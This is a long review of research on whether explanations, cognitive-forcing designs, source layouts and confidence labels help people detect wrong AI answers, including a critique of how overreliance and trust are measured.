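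In the study by Truss and colleagues, extra explanation raised perceived understanding most among people who seldom used explanation tools. This may be because they had the most to learn or because they were the easiest to impress. The measure of experience is also a little doubtful, because about 59% of participants said they used such tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high for a general online panel. Some may have thought the question was about chatbots.

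### How much understanding a decision needs

One objection to all these tests is that users don't need a mental model of the system. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* distinguishes functional understanding (knowing how to operate something) from mechanistic understanding (knowing how its parts produce its behaviour). Someone trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions rather than an account of radio waves.

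This ambiguity may explain some of the gap between ratings and test scores. People who agree that they "understand how the model works" may only mean that they can read the chart and know what to do next. If so, a poor score on a prediction test doesn't show that their ratings were wrong. Chromik and his colleagues reduced this problem by defining points on their scale, but Truss's participants rated a single general statement.

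The apartment experiments also support the objection, since the people who could best predict the model's output made no better use of the model. This fits the view that explanations help by making answers easy to check, which doesn't require users to know how the AI works.

A user who can't check an answer directly needs to know something about how the system fails. For example, a lender can't look up whether a borrower will default next year. To decide when to overrule the AI, the lender needs to know what it leaves out, such as a borrower's new job that isn't in the data. This takes much less knowledge than predicting every output, and researchers could test for it by asking people which cases the AI is likely to get wrong.

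Other people need to understand different things. A refused applicant wants to know what would change the decision. Without knowing that, they might waste a year paying off a debt that barely affected it. A data scientist repairing a model needs to know why its predictions jump at age 38, even if the person using those predictions does not.

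## Whether interface design can make people check

If people seldom check AI answers, the cause could be habit or the way chatbots present answers. But in a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers, and only 14 said they always did. About 39% said they double-check when the subject is important. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that fact-checking takes too much time.

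Interface design might change when people choose to check an AI's answers. Researchers have tried making people think before they see an answer, making checks quicker, and making mistakes easier to see. Some of these designs changed what people looked at or which answers they accepted, but there is little evidence that they improved decisions overall.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Doctors sometimes use cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", to interrupt a hasty first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on people using an AI. They showed 199 crowdworkers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour.

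A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested replacements. On a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, such as rice, and suggested replacing something else, such as carrots. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

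| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance, but people using them still did worse on these questions than people with no AI. Anyone who compared the AI's list with the photograph could have seen that an ingredient was missing. People were poor at noticing the omission, as they were with the AI reasoning about moral scenarios.

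People with the forcing designs did not make more correct choices overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Their accuracy was therefore about 5 points lower when the AI was right, and about 19 points higher when it was wrong. If those figures held for other AIs, forcing would improve accuracy with an AI that was right less than about 80% of the time and reduce it with a more accurate one. This is a rough calculation, and the 5-point loss could be due to chance.

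The experiment also doesn't show that people checked more, because Buçinca and colleagues did not measure how closely anyone studied the explanations. Someone who has already chosen an answer may stick to it without checking the explanation. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the results don't show which worked best.

### Who benefited

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but they didn't find the task more difficult. Trust and liking were slightly lower, but not significantly. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Part of their evidence is that people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. That could easily happen with any design, because people who trust the AI more follow more of its bad advice.

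The researchers also split participants by need for cognition, or how much they like effortful thinking. They conclude that forcing mostly helped high scorers. When the AI was wrong, high scorers followed it 77% of the time without forcing and 57% with it. The drop for low scorers, from 50% to 37%, was not significant.

However, both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. High scorers improved from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%. The groups differed more clearly on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. High scorers improved from 2% to 11%, while low scorers went from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. High scorers benefited most, but they also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

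Another way to force people to think is to give them only part of an explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments, one with 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations, which leave less of the work to the user, reduced it more. This favours the view that explanations help by making answers easy to check.

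### Matching claims to evidence

*PaperTrail*, a prototype from February 2026, is designed to make mistakes in a chatbot's answer easier to see. It splits the answer and the source papers into separate claims and matches them. Teal cards show relevant claims from the papers that the answer includes, and red cards show those it omits. The display also marks claims in the answer that lack support. The experiment compared PaperTrail with a baseline interface that also showed sources, where users could click a sentence to see the source passage behind it.

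The 26 participants worked in research roles at NASA. Each edited two language-model drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and one defending a paper against critical reviewers. They used *PaperTrail* for one draft and the baseline for the other.

| | Baseline | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 = draft left unedited) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
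| Confidence in their own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly, with a small to medium effect (*d* = 0.44, a little under half a standard deviation). Usability also fell significantly. Reliance and confidence did not change significantly, though reliance rose slightly.

The researchers offer three explanations for why people's behaviour didn't match their trust. Learning a new interface may have taken effort away from editing. People may have distrusted the language model but trusted the display around it. Or the display may have reassured some people and alarmed others, so the effects cancelled out.

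Practical problems could also explain much of the result. The team asked people to aim for 20 minutes per task, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a typed question. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time. The team had excluded 12 people who finished the study, some because delays had stopped them from using the information. Participants varied widely in how much they edited, which is a problem in such a small sample.

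The reliance score also measures checking poorly. It counts how many words people changed, so deleting one false sentence hardly affects it. One participant made no edits but questioned the chatbot to test its accuracy, and would have scored as fully reliant. Nobody graded the final texts, so *PaperTrail* may have improved people's edits without increasing their number.

### Where sources appear on the screen

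A simpler change is to move the sources. In a January 2026 experiment, He and Liu (*Seeing to Think?*) asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question with a chatbot that searched the web. One such question was whether the United States should provide universal health care. One group had a source list that opened on request. The other groups saw source details either when they moved the cursor over a citation, in a footer below each answer, or in a sidebar beside the text.

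| Layout | Hovers over source cards | Sources opened | Seconds spent reading sources | Citations in essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List that opens on request | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 | 5.4 |
| Card on hover | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 | 5.4 |
| Footer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 | 5.5 |
| Sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 | 5.5 |

The layout strongly affected how people explored. The sidebar and footer led to many more hovers, perhaps partly because their cards were always in the cursor's way. People opened the most sources when the details were hidden. They may have been more thorough, but they also had fewer ways to identify a source without clicking on it.

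The number of citations in the essays hardly varied. The instructions required at least four, so most people may simply have met the requirement and added one or two. Trust didn't differ significantly between layouts either.

A language model also graded the essays for critical thinking. Essays written with the sidebar scored better than those written with the list when the chatbot had cited many sources, and worse when it had cited few. The researchers, He and Liu, estimate that the sidebar's advantage began at very roughly 20 citations over the whole conversation, and the average participant saw about 26. They suggest that a sidebar helps people keep track of evidence. That is plausible, but participants' questions influenced how many citations they saw, so those who saw many may have differed in other ways. The experiment also didn't test whether anyone noticed a false claim.

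### Labels for confidence

An accurate confidence label could show people which answers to check. In their October 2026 screenshot experiment, Warren and colleagues tested several versions, including the words "high" and "low", percentages, and sentences such as one saying that plant experts agree. They call both these labels and source icons "factuality indicators".

The researchers labelled answers as high or low confidence regardless of whether they were right. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a gap as large as the one between right and wrong answers. Both gaps were small, and nobody had to act on an answer. The experiment couldn't show how much a reliable label would help.

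Interviews with eight young AI users suggest one way that confidence labels could reduce checking. One user said that confidence would help determine "how much research I should put in myself", which is sensible if the label is reliable. Another took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that." Others thought the percentage showed how much of the answer was accurate or how closely it followed its source.

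### Explanations as a conversation

People might also check better if they could ask for the explanation they need. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard that had a different explanation on each tab. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023) first reported the experiment, with 245 participants. The 2025 paper added 61 who talked to a language model.

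Participants judged ten loan applications with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. They always decided first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. Those given explanations could find out which facts had mattered most to the AI's decision or what change would have reversed it. One version of the conversation steered people towards the three facts they had named as most important to their own decision.

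| What people could use | Kept their right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's right answer when they were wrong | Correct overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Conversation with set questions | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Conversation about their own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
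| Conversation with a language model | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

All four kinds of explanation made people more likely to give up a right answer. They also made people more likely to give up a wrong one, but this increase was significant only for the conversation with set questions. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The persuasion view predicts this pattern. Everyone had decided on an answer first, so committing to an answer evidently doesn't protect people from a persuasive explanation.

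The first three explanation groups did not differ significantly in reliance. The main test showed no improvement in understanding from conversation, although according to the abstract of the 2025 paper, conversation can improve it. People who talked to the language model were less likely than dashboard users to keep their right answers. The facts they named as most important to their decisions also matched the AI's ranking least well. But because He and colleagues ran this group as a follow-up, it may have differed from the others in more than the interface.

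It may matter that the explanations described the AI's reasoning, which couldn't show whether an applicant was creditworthy. In the meal experiment, people could check the AI's list against the photograph. People judging loan applicants had no similar way to check, so more time with the explanations gave them more reasons to agree with the AI but no way to find out whether it was right.

### What the designs change

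Under the cost-of-checking rule, a design can encourage people to check by making checks easier, making them more likely to find a mistake, or giving people a stronger reason to check. The table compares the designs on these three points.

| Design | Cost of a check | Chance of finding a mistake | Motive to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first, wait or click | Adds a delay or an extra step | Gives people their own answer to compare | Interrupts quick acceptance |
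| PaperTrail | Matches claims for the user, but was slow | Points out omissions and weak support | Lowered trust in the model |
| Sources in a sidebar | Removes a click | Unchanged unless people read them | Little direct effect |
| Confidence labels | Unchanged | Unchanged | Raise or lower it, depending on the label |
| Dashboard or conversation about loans | Adds time | Little help, since the answer can't be checked | May weaken it by making the AI seem competent |

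Showing arguments for and against an answer is also meant to help users find mistakes, by giving them objections to consider. The forcing designs reduced overreliance most clearly, but their advantage may have depended on a task where people could spot the mistake once they looked. Plain source links leave most of the checking to the user.

Changing only one of the three factors may not be enough. A warning doesn't help people who have no way to check, and those who see no reason to read sources will get little use from a sidebar of good ones. No experiment with a chatbot has varied these factors together, for example by giving some people a reliable warning, some a quick way to check the doubtful claim, and some both.

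### Speed and satisfaction

Extra checking takes time even when the answer is right. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a 30-second wait reduces acceptance of its wrong answers from 64% to 48%, the average effect of the forcing designs. Over 100 answers, the user would wait 50 minutes and accept 1.6 fewer mistakes, or about 31 minutes for each mistake avoided. That may be worthwhile for drug doses, but few people would accept it when choosing a film.

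In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, a researcher named Riva says people typically abandon consumer products that demand mental effort, but thinks professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may be more willing to make that effort. The NASA researchers' experience gives some reason to doubt this. Most of them saw the value of verifying claims, but they found the display cluttered and ran short of time.

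Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would save a lot of time, but the system would have to predict when it might be wrong, and it would miss mistakes made with high confidence.

In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried a similar compromise with Hippo, a prototype that displays a model's reasoning as a tree users can edit. An early version stopped at every step for confirmation, and users soon lost patience. The later version stops only when it needs clarification, for example about the user's preferences for a trip. In a study with 16 people, participants felt more in control and more aware of the model's assumptions than with an ordinary editable display. They were also more confident in their final decisions, but this isn't evidence that they chose better, because decisions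 like these often have no right answer.

### When a checking aid reassures people

A tool for checking answers may make them look already checked. The interviewee who saw no need to verify a high-confidence answer reasoned this way. He et al. likewise conclude that both the dashboard and the conversations worked as persuasive technology.

This need not be true of every aid. *PaperTrail* lowered trust in the language model, perhaps because its red cards made problems visible at a glance. The loan explanations included charts and reasons whether the AI was right or wrong, so their presence did not signal a mistake. An aid seems less likely to falsely reassure people if it looks noticeably different when the answer is bad.

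But people may then rely on the warnings instead of checking for themselves. *PaperTrail* acknowledges that participants may have left text unedited because they trusted the system to flag anything that needed attention. That would be risky, because the system was set to let some weak evidence pass unflagged to avoid overwhelming users with alerts. In tests on two collections of scientific texts, it found 62% of the listed claims in one and 88% in the other, although a language model had written the first list, which contained errors. If the system misses an important claim in a paper, it won't show a red card when the answer leaves that claim out.

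## Whether the studies measure what they claim to

Few of the papers that propose explanations for AI systems test them on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned something like a "user evaluation" or a "human experiment". The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested an explanation with people.

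The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search required a word such as "user" or "human" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". It didn't include "user study" or "participants", two of the most common terms for this kind of work. Rong and colleagues found 97 papers with user studies at just nine conferences over five years. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 in healthcare alone, even after excluding studies with simulated AIs or with participants who lacked relevant knowledge. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true count were ten times theirs, the share would be only 7%. That is not far from the 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found at three machine-learning conferences.

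Many researchers score explanations automatically instead. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic scores and sorted them into 41 groups. These scores are useful because a person who sees a heat map highlight an odd place can't tell whether the map or the model is wrong. But they can't show whether an explanation helps anyone make a decision.

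A test with people may not show this either. Of the 128 papers that included one, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many of the papers only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an alternative that had grammatical errors or logical flaws. More careful studies have problems too, though less obvious ones.

### Trust ratings and behaviour

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI also followed its advice more often. The correlation was moderate (0.43), so self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the evidence behind the advice tended to report less reliance, while people who used the AI's explanations tended to report more. A developer who chose the display with the highest reliance ratings might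 therefore favour explanations over evidence, even if the evidence led to better decisions.

Studies that collect trust ratings should also record which answers people accept and reject. The ratings are still worth collecting because they may help predict whether people will want to use a system at all.

### Predicting the AI instead of making a decision

Researchers often replace a real decision with a proxy task, such as predicting the AI's output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the two give the same results. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. In the proxy task, 183 participants were shown each meal's true fat content and predicted whether a simulated AI would classify it as above a certain level. In the real task, 102 other participants judged the fat content themselves, and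 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

Everyone who got explanations from the AI saw two kinds. One was a set of four meals that the AI had classed as similar, and the other was a list of the main ingredients it had recognized.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute task: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Substitute task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
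| Real task: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the similar meals in the substitute task, but the ingredient lists in the real task. Yet in the real task, they caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw the similar meals. A researcher who ran the real task and asked only about trust would have chosen the display that was worse for catching mistakes.

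The two experiments used different participants, rates of pay and wording, any of which could have affected the ratings. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI but can ignore the explanation when making a real decision. Participants in the substitute task found the ingredient lists more demanding, which may be why they liked the lists less when they had to use them.

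A study can also prompt people to think harder than they normally would. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the substitute task. With so few people, that could be chance, but Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants examine them more closely. Asking people to look for errors or judge an AI's accuracy could have the same effect. Asking for a first answer before showing the AI's advice can also change how people respond, since it was one of the designs that reduced overreliance in the later forcing experiment.

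Researchers can reduce this problem by giving people a decision to make, recording it without drawing attention to it, and leaving the questions until the end. Some studies could also compare people who answer first with people who don't, to measure how much answering first changes their behaviour.

### When accepting a wrong answer is sensible

Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance by the usual definition. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance, because it depends on how the answer turned out. In their example, an AI recommends approving two loan applicants with identical files, but one repays and the other defaults. Under this definition, the lender relies appropriately by accepting the first recommendation and overrelies by accepting the second, although the lender had no way to tell the applicants apart.

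They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts reliance as appropriate when the user follows the AI or their own judgement, whichever is more likely to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, a person who is unsure can sensibly accept the AI's answer, even if it turns out to be wrong.

People with equally good outcome-graded reliance can also perform very differently. In another of their examples, Avery can identify 80% of a set of images without help and Blake can identify 50%. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both people see when it is right. Both accept all its right answers and reject all its wrong ones, so their outcome-graded reliance is equally good. With the AI's help, Avery identifies 82% of the images and Blake identifies 55%.

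Strategy-graded reliance is harder to measure because the researcher has to decide what information the user should have considered. A photographer who knows that automatic exposure often fails in snow should override it there, but one who knows only that the camera is usually right has no reason to. Similarly, accepting a wrong answer from a reliable chatbot may seem sensible, unless the user could have found the mistake by checking a source for ten seconds.

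*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a more precise method, in which researchers record each person's own prediction before showing them the AI's. They then compare the person's decisions with the best possible combination of the two predictions, and with either prediction alone. This can show how much useful information people failed to use, without treating every unlucky decision as a mistake. The method works less well when someone asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject and has no prediction of their own.

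### False trust and discernment

Suppose a user accepts a share *H* of an AI's right answers and a share *F* of its wrong ones. If the AI's accuracy is *p*, then false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is

false trust = (1 − *p*) × *F* ÷ [*p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *F*]

Palod and colleagues reported this measure for an AI that was right half the time. The measure depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. The next table shows this for a user who accepts 75% of the AI's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones.

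| Out of 1,000 answers | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 375 | 675 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 275 | 55 |
| False trust | 42% | 8% |
| User's correct judgements | 60% | 72% |
| Correct judgements if the user accepted everything | 50% | 90% |

The user behaves the same way in both columns, but false trust falls from 42% to 8%. Two studies of the same display could therefore report very different levels of false trust only because one used a better AI. The share of correct judgements is misleading too, since someone who accepts everything scores higher than this user when the AI is right 90% of the time.

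Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, avoids this problem by separating two things:

- discernment (*d*′) = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- readiness to accept = ½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(55%) is 0.13 and *z*(75%) is 0.67. The user in the table has a discernment of 0.55 and a readiness of 0.40 with either AI. Textbooks usually reverse the sign of the second measure and call it the criterion, *c*. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has zero discernment. The formulas fail for anyone who accepts or rejects every answer, so researchers need to show each person many answers or use a statistical correction.

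Applying the formulas to the average agreement rates in Kim and colleagues' Theta experiment helps show what the explanations did:

| What Theta showed | Discernment | Readiness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Explanations made people about 0.25 points more willing to accept answers, whether or not they also had sources. Sources mainly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When people had both, they accepted more wrong answers than with sources alone, but they were almost as good at telling them from right ones. The explanation seems to have made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, rather than making the sources less useful. These figures are rough because they come from averages over different people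 and questions.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar. Explanations raised its overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on acceptance did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the higher scores as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

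### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

Studies that ask people for an answer before and after they see the AI's advice can measure how far it changed their minds. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes two common measures. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their answer to match the AI's, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates it from only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. For numerical estimates, "weight of advice" measures how far people move towards the AI's figure. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

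Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two separate scores:

- relative AI reliance = times the user switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all the times the user starts wrong and the AI is right
- relative self-reliance = times the user keeps a right answer when the AI is wrong ÷ all the times the user starts right and the AI is wrong

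Some studies measure separately how well people follow good advice and how well they resist bad advice. A perfect user would score 100% on both measures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 took this approach.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the scores on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. One group saw only the AI's advice, and the other also saw the words that had influenced that advice. Explanations raised the score for following good advice from 29.6% to 38.9%, a barely statistically significant increase. The score for resisting bad advice fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that explanations reduced underreliance without simply making people accept more advice.

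The result is less clear when the two scores are read together. Without explanations, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong. They barely distinguished good advice from bad, and scored high on resisting bad advice because they seldom changed their minds. With explanations, the rates were 38.9% and 30.5%. The gap between the rates, which reflects discernment, grew from 1.5 to 8.4 percentage points, but a rough calculation suggests that this increase could easily be due to chance.

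When a study reports only one score, the choice of score can also make a display look like a success or a failure. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples helped people follow good advice more than explanations that only listed important features. But people who saw examples were worse at resisting bad advice than people who saw no explanation.

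Both scores leave out cases where the user and the AI start with the same answer, including when both are wrong. They also require the user to answer first, so they don't suit chatbot users who ask because they have no idea. For those users, it is probably better to measure how often they accept right and wrong answers, compared with a group that sees no explanation.

### Too many mistakes and unusual questions

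The AI in the hotel experiment was right 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that participants saw it get only half right. Selecting for mistakes reduces the number of answers each participant has to see. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a participant would otherwise have to see about 200 answers to encounter 10 mistakes.

If the AI in a study makes more mistakes than a realistic one would, people may notice and become more careful than they would be with a better AI. Researchers can recalculate false trust or overall accuracy for a more realistic error rate, but they can't assume that people would still behave the same way. A better solution is to give different groups AIs with different error rates and see whether people's discernment or readiness changes. The groups with low error rates would see few mistakes per person, so the study would need to show those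 people many more answers or recruit more people.

Difficult questions cause a similar problem, because an explanation that can't help with them might work well on ordinary ones. People working alone judged about 55% of the hotel reviews correctly, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they had little knowledge to compare with the AI's advice. The Theta experiment used questions that most people get wrong, which is why discernment was negative when people saw only the answer. Planted mistakes may instead make explanations look more helpful than they are, if those mistakes are easier to spot than the ones an AI makes naturally.

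The best remedy is to sample questions from real use and keep the mistakes the AI makes on them. Researchers should also use many questions, so that one strange question can't determine the result, as the one about the apartment with three bathrooms nearly did.

### Participants, stakes and time

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited lay people or crowdworkers, about 45% used tasks that weren't relevant to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. These choices make experiments cheaper and easier to control, but the results are weak evidence of how a doctor or lawyer would use an AI at work.

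Low pay can also make it sensible not to check. Participants in the hotel experiment earned 12 cents for each correct decision. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a check would always catch the mistake, checking would earn a participant an extra 1.2 cents on average. Someone who values their time at €10 an hour should spend only about four seconds on it. If that person skips the check, we can't conclude that they would skip it when deciding on a drug dose.

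Studies with experts tend to have too few participants. The 82 healthcare studies, in which most participants had medical training, averaged 34.5 people each, and about half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. If researchers split 16 people into two equal groups, they can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, which is a very large effect. To detect an effect the size of *PaperTrail*'s on trust (0.44), they would need about 80 people in each group. Hospitals or firms could reach these numbers by running the same experiment together, and they would need fewer people if each expert used every display.

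Most experiments also last a single session, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers know little about how reliance develops over time. Regular users might learn the kinds of mistakes an AI makes, or they might stop reading its explanations, as the students did when the same page kept appearing. An explanation could therefore look better or worse in a single session than it would after a month. A longer study should also let people discover the consequences of some of their mistakes, because that is how they would learn in ordinary life.

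### Results from older models

Several experiments on reasoning used GPT-4V, DeepSeek R1 and other models that newer ones have since replaced. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and their mistakes may be harder to notice. For example, some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers, which probably helped people reject those answers. If newer models rarely contradict themselves so plainly, their explanations may do less to help people reject wrong answers.

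Some findings should last longer than others. Whether people open links probably depends more on their habits and the page layout than on the model. Truss and colleagues also got similar ratings with GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol. But results that depend on the kind of mistake an AI makes could go out of date quickly. Researchers could rerun the experiment with the same task and each new model's own mistakes. They would need to publish their questions and materials for others to do the same.

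### A correlation between explainability and trust

Combining many studies can make up for small samples, but not for measuring the wrong thing. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies, chosen from 1,305 search results between 2017 and 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20 (margin of error 0.17 to 0.22). They call this "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. It is weak by the scale they cite, and would account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

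The studies' subjects varied widely, from data governance to interface design, and the review focused mainly on AI that doesn't generate text or images. Atf and Lewis report that 60 studies measured trust by questionnaire and 30 by interviews, observation or similar methods. Their selection rules excluded qualitative studies without suitable statistics, so it is unclear how those 30 contributed a correlation.

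They also don't separate experiments that added or removed an explanation from surveys in which the same people rated both explainability and trust. A survey can show a correlation between the two ratings because people who like a system rate everything about it highly.

The results varied much more than chance would explain. A rough calculation from the reported variation suggests that the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.37. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular explanation would do.

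Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations help, because a study in which an explanation persuaded people to trust an AI that was usually wrong would still add to the positive correlation. A pooled correlation also can't be used to distinguish the informing view from the persuasion view if it ignores whether the AI deserved the trust.

Studies of decisions are less encouraging. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's performance with and without explanations. A more recent meta-analysis by Haag found that adding explanations had a small benefit over AI advice alone.

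### A study that could separate the three views

Researchers could test the views against each other by showing people a chatbot's answers to questions they would plausibly ask, and randomly assigning them to see the answer alone or with one of four additions. The views imply different effects for each addition, compared with the answer alone.

| Addition to the answer | If explanations inform | If explanations persuade | If cheap checking is what matters |
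|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate account of how the AI got its answer, which can't settle whether it is right | Better discernment | More readiness to accept | Little change |
| Fluent text of the same length with no useful content | Little change | More readiness to accept | Little change |
| A link to the exact passage that settles the question | Better discernment | More readiness to accept | Better discernment |
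| A link to the same passage, buried in a long document | Better discernment for people who find it | More readiness to accept | Little change, unless a mistake is costly |

The first two additions would be the most useful for telling the views apart. If an accurate account of the AI's reasoning improved discernment even though people couldn't use it to verify the answer, that would be strong evidence for the informing view. If empty text made people accept answers as often as a real explanation did, that would favour the persuasion view. The two links would have the same content, so a difference in their results would show how much the effort of checking matters.

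Half of the participants should lose a meaningful amount of money for accepting a wrong answer, and the other half very little. If the links work by persuading people, there is no particular reason for the stakes to change the effect of one link more than the other. If they work by making answers easier to check, higher stakes should mainly help people who have to search for the passage, because the exact passage is worth checking even when a mistake costs little.

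Researchers should report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, and record whether people opened the links. To reliably detect a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 55% to 45%, they would need about 390 people in each group if each person saw one wrong answer, or fewer if each saw several. They would need more people to test whether stakes change the effect.

Before the experiment, a separate group should measure how long it takes to check each answer with each addition, so that nobody can later explain away a failure by saying the check was too hard.
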